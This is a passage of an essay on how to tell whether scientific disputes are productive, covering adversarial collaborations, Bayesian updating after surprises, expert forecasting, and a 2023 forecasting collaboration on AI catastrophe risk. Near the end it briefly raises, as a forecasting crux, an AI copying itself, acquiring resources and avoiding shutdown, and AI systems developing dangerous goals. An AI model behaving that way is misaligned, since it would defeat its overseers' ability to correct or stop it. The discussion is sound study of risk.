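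Kahneman and two colleagues named the method in 2001 and believed it was new. They acknowledged in an *Erratum* (2001) that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had run a similar project in 1988, on whether people work harder towards goals they helped to set. Researchers have since used the method in fields from economics to parapsychology, and the Forecasting Research Institute has applied it to AI risk.

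*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) presents a protocol along with its results. Under the protocol, opponents name findings that would change their minds at least somewhat, and a neutral arbiter records how they say they would interpret unwelcome findings. They also accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other withdraws.

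### The conjunction effect

Their dispute was about Linda, a fictional 31-year-old who is outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and took part in antinuclear demonstrations. In the early 1980s Amos Tversky and Kahneman found that most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction effect. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group, without considering which group contains the other.

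Hertwig objected that "and" is ambiguous. "We invited friends and colleagues" means that everyone in either group was invited. People who read "bank tellers and active feminists" this way make no mistake if they give it a higher number than "bank tellers". In Hertwig's experiment, students estimated that of 1,000 women like Linda, an average of 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". With the clearer phrase "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the average was 125.

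The two sides then looked for a phrase on which their predictions differed, and chose "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig expected this phrase to remove the effect, and Kahneman did not. Both expected the effect to disappear if "who are" replaced "and are". Mellers, the arbiter, asked different groups of students how many of 100 people like Linda fit each description. The table gives the average answers.

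| Description | Experiment 1: one extra category | Experiment 2: no extra categories | Experiment 3: five extra categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | Not asked |

In the first experiment, each student also estimated the number in an extra category, high school teachers. The effect appeared with all three phrases, so Hertwig was wrong about "and are" and both men were wrong about "who are". But a similar story about a man named James produced no effect, and the researchers suspected that the extra category was influencing the answers. For the second experiment, Hertwig proposed removing that category, and the effect disappeared with both of his phrases. For the third, Kahneman proposed adding several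 categories and asking students to rank them first, and the effect returned.

No one had predicted this pattern. Kahneman thought that comparing several categories leads people to judge by resemblance, while a single question gives them time to notice the wording. Hertwig pointed out that the extra categories in the third experiment had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but hardly changed the one for "and are", so the choice of categories could create the effect. They never agreed on an explanation, but Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one of the causes, and Kahneman accepted that people do not always judge by resemblance. As a new test, Kahneman proposed repeating the second experiment while distracting the students. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, later replicated and extended the study,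 and its results went against Hertwig's original claim.

### Working memory

A single paper gives theorists little time to adjust. *How do scientific views change?* (Cowan, Belletier and colleagues, 2020) describes a collaboration that lasted several years and involved three theories of working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. According to the multicomponent theory, separate systems store and process information. The time-based resource-sharing theory holds that memories fade unless attention refreshes them. The embedded-processes theory says that attention can hold only about three items. Under the last two theories, a demanding task should compete with memory for attention.

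*Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory* (Doherty, Belletier and colleagues, 2018) reported four experiments that tested three theories of working memory. Participants saw a series of letters, checked simple sums for ten seconds and then recalled the letters. The researchers had first adjusted the difficulty of each task until the person got about 80% right when doing it alone. The multicomponent theory predicted that combining the tasks would not reduce performance, while the other two predicted that it would. A later study tested people aged 18 to 81. Two laboratories ran each study in parallel, and the teams preregistered most of their predictions, filing them publicly before collecting the data.

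| Finding | Multicomponent | Time-based resource sharing | Embedded processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering letters hardly affected arithmetic | Predicted | Not predicted | Not predicted |
| Arithmetic reduced memory for letters | Not predicted | Predicted | Predicted |
| Combining the tasks cost older people more | Not predicted | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Older people were as good at giving one task priority | Predicted | Predicted | Not predicted |

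Each theory correctly predicted two of the four findings, though the findings may not matter equally to each theory. Cowan and colleagues admit that their views "remain rather entrenched", and suspect that any one of the groups would have presented the same data as favoring its own theory. Even so, all three groups adopted the adjustment for individual ability, although only the multicomponent theory needed it, and two of them derived new predictions about aging. Because they trusted the shared data, they also had to explain results they might have preferred to ignore. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, a review by supporters of that model, lists the need for researchers to study one another's models in depth as one of the project's strengths.

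### The Cogitate test of theories of consciousness

The most ambitious of these collaborations compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain suddenly amplifies the information and broadcasts it widely. In this theory, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain.

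Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Nature*, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Leading proponents of both theories helped design the study and preregister the predictions and the criteria for failure. Neutral teams, known as the Cogitate Consortium, collected and analyzed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers used functional MRI with 120 of them, magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, with 102, and electrodes inside the skull with the other 34, who were epilepsy patients. For the first two groups, the teams refined their methods on a third of the usable data and ran the final tests on the rest.

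| Question | Workspace theory predicted | IIT predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what a person sees? | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Best at the back, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex | Faces and objects could be told apart in both places, but the direction a face pointed reliably only at the back |
| How does the brain maintain an image? | Short prefrontal bursts when it appears and disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it is visible | No burst at the end among 655 prefrontal electrodes in the main analysis; 25 of 657 at the back tracked the duration |
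| Which areas synchronize? | Areas that respond to the image and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | Those areas and early visual areas, throughout | The preregistered measure supported neither |

The missing burst is the strongest evidence against workspace theory. Weak signals are unlikely to explain it, because the same prefrontal areas responded clearly when an image appeared, and the analysis found bursts at both the beginning and the end in other parts of the brain. IIT's main failure was the lack of sustained synchronization at the back of the brain. The evidence for this is weaker, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. IIT passed the test on duration, but the brain's signal of which way a face pointed did not last, although participants could see this the whole time. A second measure of how areas communicate, which the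 teams had not preregistered for this purpose, fitted workspace theory better than IIT.

The consortium declined to name a winner, and each camp published its own interpretation alongside the results. The experiment had tested where and when the brain activity occurs, because nobody can yet easily test the mathematical core of either theory. Supporters can therefore revise their claims about the brain and keep the core. Part of the problem is that every theory must make a prediction about the experiment. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another adversarial collaboration on consciousness, warns that this requirement can lead opponents to settle for testing only a peripheral prediction.

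### The pseudoscience letter

The first Cogitate results became public in June 2023, when the neuroscientist Christof Koch, a supporter of IIT, also conceded a 25-year-old bet with the philosopher David Chalmers. The theory received much publicity. On 15 September, 124 researchers posted a letter that called IIT "pseudoscience", as Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reported. According to Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023), the signatories feared that taking IIT seriously could do harm in medicine and ethics, while their critics feared that the accusation would damage the whole field. Chalmers, a co-author of the Cogitate study, wrote that IIT had many problems but that calling it pseudoscience was like "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute", in a post that Down To Earth's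 *Nobody knows how consciousness works* reproduces.

The critics had a serious argument. According to The New York Times (2025), they objected that IIT implies even plants might be slightly conscious, and that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. Ferrante and colleagues largely accept the point about the experiment. But calling a theory "pseudoscience" suggests that it does not deserve an answer, and gives its supporters nothing to test. The critics came closer to engagement in March 2025, when they set out their objections in more detail in Nature Neuroscience. Giulio Tononi, who proposed IIT, and his colleagues replied there that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (Gomez-Marin and Seth, 2025) assessed the charge and looked for lessons that might help the field.

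The experiments continued in the meantime. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, and its co-authors include Koch, Tononi and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache. Consciousness science had one of the closest collaborations between rivals in any field and, within months, an attempt to expel one of those rivals from science. Observers should therefore judge engagement between particular camps, because a single verdict on the field would overlook either the collaboration or the attempted expulsion.

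### When the leaders keep their views

Critics of adversarial collaboration usually object that it rarely changes participants' minds. Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) argues that such projects are rare, do not overcome bias and often end only in agreement that "more research is needed". Kahneman himself expected few minds to change, and predicted that the consciousness theorists would break their promise to take unwelcome results seriously.

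Participants' own accounts partly support the objection. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, the survey of 29 scholars described earlier, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Nobody said the results had favored the opponent, and five thought their opponent should have moved further. Winners may have been more willing to respond, but some of these accounts are probably self-serving.

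A recent exception is a dispute about how people perceive minorities. People tend to overestimate the percentage of minority faces in a display, and two camps disagreed about whether they overestimate more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, published in June 2026, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to list the camps' conflicting claims and propose experiments. The researchers refined these proposals into two preregistered experiments that varied the ethnicity of the faces and the ethnic makeup of the participants' communities. Participants did overestimate more when the faces belonged to a local minority, and the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the language models helped. The narrowness of the question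 may have mattered more than the models, since neither camp had to give up a general theory of the mind.

The best reply to the objection is that the evidence is mainly for people outside the dispute. Cowan and colleagues expect their shared data to help researchers who are not committed to any of the three theories. Suppose a camp chooses a design that favors its own theory, so that its experiment has a 90% chance of supporting the theory if the theory is true and a 60% chance if it is false. A supportive result should raise a neutral reader's credence in the theory from 50% to only 60%. If the opposing camps agree on a design with chances of 80% and 20%, a supportive result should raise it to 80%, even if neither camp changes its view at all.

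It is unclear how often this happens, because the studies described here recorded the views of participants, not readers. Isch and colleagues surveyed only scholars who had completed their joint projects. Most thought the joint work was better than their other work, and none thought it was worse. Kahneman gives behavioral priming, the study of how subtle cues affect what people do, as an example of a field that moved on without its leaders. By his account, its researchers never conceded, but graduate students learned to avoid the topic after other laboratories failed to repeat the findings. This supports the idea that newcomers can respond to evidence that leaders reject, but it does not show that collaboration is necessary, since the priming researchers had mostly refused to cooperate.

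Adversarial collaborations are rare, so finding one is much more informative than not finding one. If 5% of productive disputes and 1% of stalemates had one, finding one would multiply the odds that a dispute is productive by five, while not finding one would lower them by only about 4%. Opponents may be more willing to collaborate when their dispute is already going well. If so, the collaboration is responsible for less of the progress, but it is still a useful sign that the dispute is productive.

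## Changing one's mind after a surprise

When a camp states in advance what it expects from a test, it also implies how far it should change its mind if the test goes against it. The fourth marker is present when a camp gets a result it thought unlikely and changes its stated credences, or its theory, by roughly that much. The camp does not have to adopt its opponents' view.

### How large a change a surprise requires

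Suppose a researcher is 90% confident in a model that gives an event a 2% chance, and puts the remaining 10% on a rival model that gives it a 40% chance. If the event happens, the odds on the first model should fall from 9:1 to 9:20, because the event was 20 times as probable under the rival. The researcher should now be 31% confident in the first model and consider the rival more than twice as likely.

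If the event had not happened, the credence would have risen to 94%. Before the test, the researcher should have given the event a probability of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%. So about 94 times in 100, the correct response is to raise the credence by less than four points, and the other six times it is to lower it by 59 points. An observer could watch a perfectly rational researcher go through several such tests without seeing a change of mind.

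Some surprises require only a small change. If the rival model had given the event a probability of 3% instead of 40%, the event would have lowered the researcher's credence only from 90% to 86%, because it would have been almost as unlikely on the rival model as on the researcher's. To work out what share of the required change someone made, an observer needs to know the person's credence in the model before the event and the probability that each of the two models gave the event beforehand. In the first example, someone who ends at 55% has made 59% of the required change, and someone who ends at 79% has made 19%.

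### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Few people leave such complete records, but some repeatedly state their credence in the same claim. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021) devised a test for such a series of credences that works even if the observer does not know what evidence the person saw or how they should have interpreted it.

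Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a credence. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the credence at the time. It is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and it is zero when the person is certain. For someone who starts with an accurate credence and updates by Bayes' rule, the two are linked over any period:

expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

If the question is eventually settled, no uncertainty remains at the end, so the expected total movement is p(1 − p) at the start.

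The proof is short. When a credence goes from p to q, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). A rational person cannot expect their own credence to rise or fall on average, so the average value of q is p, and the average of the expression is zero.

The paper's 2019 working version illustrates this with two tosses of a fair coin. Before the first toss, the credence in two heads is 25%. If the first toss is tails, the credence drops to 0% and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The first toss is equally likely to be heads or tails, so the expected movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

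Suppose someone's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.6, back to 0.5, up to 0.6 again and back to 0.5. The four changes of 0.1 give a movement of 4 × 0.1² = 0.04, but the uncertainty is 0.25 at both the start and the end, so the reduction is 0. If this pattern recurs over many questions, the person is probably overreacting to news or forgetting what they knew earlier. Too little movement for the certainty gained points to underreaction or confirmation bias.

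A single record is weak evidence, because the equality holds only on average. When the researcher correctly dropped from 90% to 31%, for example, their uncertainty rose from 0.09 to 0.21. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that on a question that starts at 50% and is eventually settled, a rational person's movement exceeds 2.69 at most 5% of the time. Someone who moved ten points at a time would need 269 changes to reach that figure. Augenblick and Rabin think the true cutoff is nearer 1.31, which would still take 131 changes.

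A single record cannot show that someone moved too little. Suppose a politician will win an election unless they make a gaffe, and has a 50% chance of getting through the last 100 days without one. If no gaffe comes, a rational observer's credence in a win rises from 50% to 100% in steps of less than one point, and the total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, is only about 0.003. Each day without a gaffe was evidence, even though the observer seems to have drifted into certainty without learning anything. In the other half of cases, a gaffe would have caused a large movement by sending the credence straight to zero.

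Many records together are more informative than one. For 200 independent questions that all start at 50%, the expected total movement is 50, and a rational person's total has at most a 5% chance of falling outside 14.6 to 85.4. With 20 questions, this test has no lower limit. Augenblick and Rabin developed a stronger test that pools changes from different questions. They applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others.

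This is compatible with the finding that forecasters who revise more often are more accurate, because frequent revisions can be small, and squaring makes small changes add little to the total. Ten steps of one percentage point give a movement of 0.001, whereas a single jump of ten points gives 0.01.

People whose beliefs move too much overall can still respond too little to surprises. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler's *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. An event that is 20 times as probable under a rival's model is strong evidence. A camp might therefore revise its view too much with each month's news and too little after the one result that should have changed it.

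The test has another limitation in science, where many disputes are about quantities. If an astronomer reports only a best estimate of the Hubble constant each year, an observer who does not know how wide a range the astronomer considered possible cannot judge any sequence of estimates too erratic to be rational. For the test to work, the astronomer would have to report that range as well.

### How experts defend failed forecasts

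The best-known evidence on how experts respond to surprises is in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Over almost 20 years, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. Jason Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. Most questions offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10.

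The experts were often surprised. Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events they were 90% sure of happened only about 70% of the time. So they were wrong about three times as often as they expected.

For some forecasts, Tetlock also asked experts how likely each outcome would be if their own view of the situation was correct, and how likely if the main rival view was. He could then calculate how much Bayes' rule required them to change their confidence in their view, and compare that with the change they made. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, made 19% of the required change after a surprise. "Foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand ones, made 59%. In some exercises the hedgehogs became more confident in the view that had just failed.

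Part of the trouble was that, when making a forecast, few experts allowed for the possibility that their view was wrong. In the first example above, an expert who didn't would give the event a 2% chance instead of 5.8%. Afterwards, many remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, and people who think they saw an event coming have no reason to change their minds.

Those who accepted that they had been wrong often had a defense, commonly that the predicted event had almost happened. An expert who expected Canada to break up, for example, could point to Quebec's 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by little more than one percentage point. A close result is indeed different evidence from a clear one. The following table uses invented probabilities for such a referendum.

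| Outcome | If the expert's view is right | If the rival view is right | Credence of an expert who started at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separatists win | 90% | 10% | 99% |
| Separatists lose narrowly | 8% | 30% | 71% |
| Separatists lose clearly | 2% | 60% | 23% |

So the narrow loss is a partial defense. The expert's confidence should fall to 71% instead of 23%, but it should not stay at 90%. Anyone who uses this defense must also accept that the people who predicted the separatists' defeat were nearly wrong and deserve less credit. Tetlock's experts often excused their own near misses, but hardly any made the same allowance for an opponent.

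Others said that they were right about the trend and wrong only about the timing. This can be true, but a forecast with a deadline already includes the chance of delay. Suppose an expert is 70% confident in a theory that gives a regime an 80% chance of falling within five years, and the rival theory gives it 10%. The first theory's remaining 20% includes the chance of a later fall, so if the regime survives the five years, the expert's confidence in that theory should drop to 34%. Some hedgehogs argued that five or ten years was too short to test claims about long-term trends. But as Jason Collins notes, they held opposing ideologies, so only a few of them could be right about where the world was heading.

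Another defense was that the expert had made "the right mistake", because a false alarm would do less harm than a missed danger. That can justify a warning or a precaution, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down, but it does not justify assigning the danger a high probability. Tetlock adjusted his scoring to allow for such priorities, and the hedgehogs still did worse.

Foxes also had a weakness, because people who find many possibilities plausible can be too easily swayed by imagining one in detail. Tetlock asked some experts to break a question about Canada's future into detailed scenarios and give each a probability. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 across all these experts and 2.09 among the foxes. Even after the foxes corrected their totals to 1, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

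### When it is fair to blame an assumption

Some defenses of a theory after a failed prediction are sound. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment never tests a theory in isolation. A prediction also depends on other assumptions, for example that the instrument works or that no other object is disturbing the one under study. A failed prediction shows that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which.

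In September 2011 the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory in central Italy had arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. Most physicists kept their confidence in relativity and suspected the timing equipment. The following year the team found a loose fiber-optic cable in the timing system. The physicists had responded correctly, but an observer who expected them to change their minds after every surprise would have faulted them.

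Bayes' rule shows how much to doubt a theory, and how much to doubt an auxiliary assumption, after a surprising observation. Suppose someone is 90% confident in the theory and initially considers it independent of the assumption. Suppose also that the observation is impossible if both are true and equally likely in every other case. The person's new confidence in the theory then depends on how much they trusted the assumption before the test.

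| Confidence in the assumption before | Confidence in the theory after | Confidence in the assumption after |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 13% |
| 80% | 64% | 29% |
| 95% | 31% | 66% |

Someone who was 95% sure of the instrument has to lower their confidence in the theory to 31%, as in the first example, while someone who had real doubts about the instrument can keep most of theirs. Lowering the 95% to 60% only after seeing an unwelcome result would be cheating, and others can detect it only if the 95% was recorded before the test. The physicists in 2011 were in an unusual position because relativity had passed so many tests. If they began with 99.999% confidence in relativity and 99% in the timing, the same calculation leaves their confidence in relativity at 99.9%.

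Once people blame an assumption for a surprise, they have to repair it, and some repairs are better than others. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's law of gravity predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of every large planet. He calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position.

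Le Verrier later tried the same repair for Mercury, whose orbit also shifts slightly more than Newton's law predicts. He proposed a planet closer to the Sun, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades without success, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained the shift without a new planet. Both repairs were legitimate when Le Verrier made them, because each gave astronomers somewhere to look and could have been proved wrong. Supporters of Vulcan could have explained the failed searches by saying that it was a swarm of bodies too small for any telescope to see, but then astronomers would have had nothing to look for.

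Lakatos based his distinction between progressive and degenerating programmes on this difference. It also affects how much confidence a repair can restore. Suppose a researcher's credence in a model has fallen to 31%, and the repaired model gives some new observation an 80% chance while the rival gives it 10%. If the observation is made, the researcher's credence recovers to 78%. If the repair only explains the earlier failure, the credence stays at 31% because there is no new evidence for the model. A fair response to a surprise is therefore to lower one's confidence at once and regain it later if the repaired model correctly predicts something new.

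If a camp explains away a surprising result by blaming an assumption it could test, the defense weakens each year the assumption goes untested. Raymond Davis could check within his own experiment whether he was losing argon atoms, so nobody had to suspect his tank indefinitely.

### Holding firm against equally good scientists

Science may do better when some people refuse to give way, which is a serious objection to treating changes of mind as a sign of health. Cocchiaro and Trpin see a puzzle here, because many epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and rational belief, think scientists should move towards the view of a colleague who disagrees with them.

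Conciliationists think that people who learn that an epistemic peer, someone equally well placed to judge the question, has a different credence should move their own significantly closer to it. In the standard example, two friends split a restaurant bill equally and each work out the share. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They are equally good at arithmetic, at least one of them has made a mistake, and neither has any special reason to think it was the other. Both should become less confident in their answers. Some conciliationists think the friends should split the difference between their credences, while others think a smaller change is enough.

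Cocchiaro and Trpin apply this to a dispute from the spring of 2020. Johan Giesecke, an adviser to Sweden's public health agency, and Neil Ferguson, who led Imperial College's COVID-19 team, disagreed about how many infected people would die and how much difference strict measures would make in the long run. They had much the same data, mainly from China and Italy, and neither changed his position.

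Cocchiaro and Trpin consider several excuses for not conciliating and reject them:

- Scientists differ too much in training and methods to be peers. But two laboratories that work in different ways can have equally good records, and that is enough.
- The evidence allows more than one reasonable view. Even so, two people with different credences cannot both be equally close to the truth, and neither knows who is further away. (This is slightly too strong, since credences of 40% and 60% would be equally far from the truth if the truth were a value of 50%, but it holds for a claim that is simply true or false.)
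- The colleague's error on this question shows that they are not a peer after all. By that reasoning, an undergraduate could dismiss two winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.
- Most experts agree with one side. Ferguson said so in April 2020, but little of the research had been through peer review, and the epidemiologists he knew may have shared his background instead of reaching their views independently.

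Defenders of the opposite position, steadfastness, usually argue that it benefits the community. Joseph Priestley held on to the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and many naturalists resisted Darwin until they died. Such people can force the majority to find better arguments and, as in Santana's simulation, help a community reach the correct theory.

Tetlock's data contain a hint of the same effect. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. It beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, whereas the foxes' average beat only 70% of individual foxes. The hedgehogs' errors were large but went in different directions, so they partly canceled out. Averaging does not help if the stubborn people all lean the same way.

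Cocchiaro and Trpin think the better norm depends on the situation. Holding firm is easier to justify if more evidence is on the way, as when two teams investigate different causes of a rare disease. Giving way is more reasonable when no further inquiry is likely, as when two friends with equally good eyesight disagree about whether a distant car was a Jeep or a Land Rover. Urgency complicates the choice, because a government may have to act on a scientist's view before anyone can test it. They cite research concluding that the human costs in Sweden would have been significantly lower under stricter measures.

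The objection is stronger against a rule that scientists must always move towards their colleagues' views than against the marker, which concerns how they respond to outcomes. A scientist may have good reason to stay 90% confident in a model after learning that an equally able colleague is only 10% confident in it. But if an event then occurs that this model gave a 2% chance and the colleague's gave 40%, the scientist's confidence should still fall to 31%. Only the more radical argument, that communities benefit when some members resist strong evidence, directly conflicts with the marker.

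### Pursuing a theory without believing it

That argument assumes, as Zollman's model does, that people work only on theories they believe. Real scientists can also work on theories they don't believe. In 1977 Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. He thought a new theory could be worth pursuing because it was solving problems quickly, even if an older one had solved more and still deserved acceptance. Šešelja's proposal to separate belief from pursuit relies on the same distinction.

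A simple calculation shows why this can be sensible. Suppose that exactly one of two theories is true, and that each laboratory working on the true one has an independent 50% chance of a breakthrough. After a surprise, a researcher thinks their old theory has a 31% chance of being true and its rival 69%. Four laboratories already work on the rival, and nobody else works on the old theory. A fifth laboratory working on the rival would raise the chance of a breakthrough by only about 2 percentage points, because if the rival is true, the other four would probably produce one anyway. Working on the old theory instead would raise it by 15.5 points. So the researcher can think the old theory is probably false and still have a good reason to work on it.

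A researcher can reasonably keep working on a theory long after ceasing to believe it, but only while it has enough chance of success. In the same calculation, if the researcher's credence in the old theory fell to 1%, working on it would add only half a point, while joining the other four laboratories would add 3.

It is less clear whether people can do this in practice. Scientists may find it hard to sustain years of difficult work without conviction, and one who gives their own theory a 31% chance in a grant proposal may lose the grant to someone who sounds certain. Some of Tetlock's experts could have said in their defense that confident forecasters attract more attention than accurate ones. Scientists have reasons to claim more confidence than they feel, especially in public.

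When a camp continues its research after a failed prediction, an observer cannot tell whether its members are ignoring the result or have become less confident in their view but kept working. Asking them anonymously, before and after the result, for the probability that their view is correct would show which.

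## AI catastrophe: what the two camps predict and whether they are converging

The dispute over AI catastrophe is about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or harm on a comparable scale, before 2100. The concerned camp often puts the probability at 10% or more, while the skeptical camp usually puts it below 1%. Such an estimate is often called a "P(doom)", short for "probability of doom". Harford notes in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that the term has only recently become mainstream, and quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%.

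Views vary within each camp. When the Forecasting Research Institute assembled 11 people from each in 2023, the skeptics' initial probabilities of catastrophe ranged from 0.0000001% to 3%, and those of the concerned participants from 4% to 65%. The highest estimate among the skeptics was therefore only one percentage point below the lowest in the other group. Many of the skeptics also described themselves as concerned about AI, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

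Support for caution doesn't show which camp someone belongs to. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% might favor that as strongly as one who puts it at 25%.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

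The institute had measured the gap between the camps the year before, in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organizers rewarded persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not properly understood the case for worry, while others thought the experts might be spending too much time with people who agreed with them.

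To find out, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) brought 22 people together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The skeptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

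The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent a median of 31. They read background material and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each of them had a video call with someone from the other group, where they had to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The staff turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts and developed four for forecasts of about an hour each.

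The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year.

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Skeptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
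| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians fell from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six gave a reason unrelated to the skeptics' arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than they had expected. One of the three went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell, so the group didn't clearly move in either direction.

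The groups did get closer, but news seems to have contributed more to this than two months of discussion did. The convergence may also be fragile, since someone who lowers a forecast because regulation looks likely should raise it again if the regulation does not come.

### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against poor engagement as a reason, since both groups had put in many hours and could summarize each other's arguments well.

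Different expectations about the next few years did not explain much of the disagreement either. The best convergent crux was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments for the danger, but such a demonstration would have made them more worried. The concerned participants would have been less worried if several more years of progress passed without one. But for the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap only from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

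Part of the difficulty was that the two groups were uncertain about different things. The concerned group would have learned most from research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The skeptics wanted to know about the development of lethal technologies and about AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Research on one group's questions would often not change the other group's mind. Findings about AI's near-term economic effects, or about progress in many of its capabilities, would have done little to change either group's mind.

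Each group also said it would learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds by 2030. That can be reasonable, because peers who change their minds have probably learned something. But waiting for peers to change their minds can't settle the dispute, because someone has to respond to the evidence first.

Expectations about the more distant future explained more of the gap. Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group. If we assume, for simplicity, that only AI this powerful could cause an existential catastrophe, the concerned group's 20% forecast implies a 23% chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives, while the skeptics' 0.12% implies a 0.13% chance. On this rough calculation, the whole disagreement is about what happens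 after such AI arrives.

When asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median skeptic 2450. The two groups also disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

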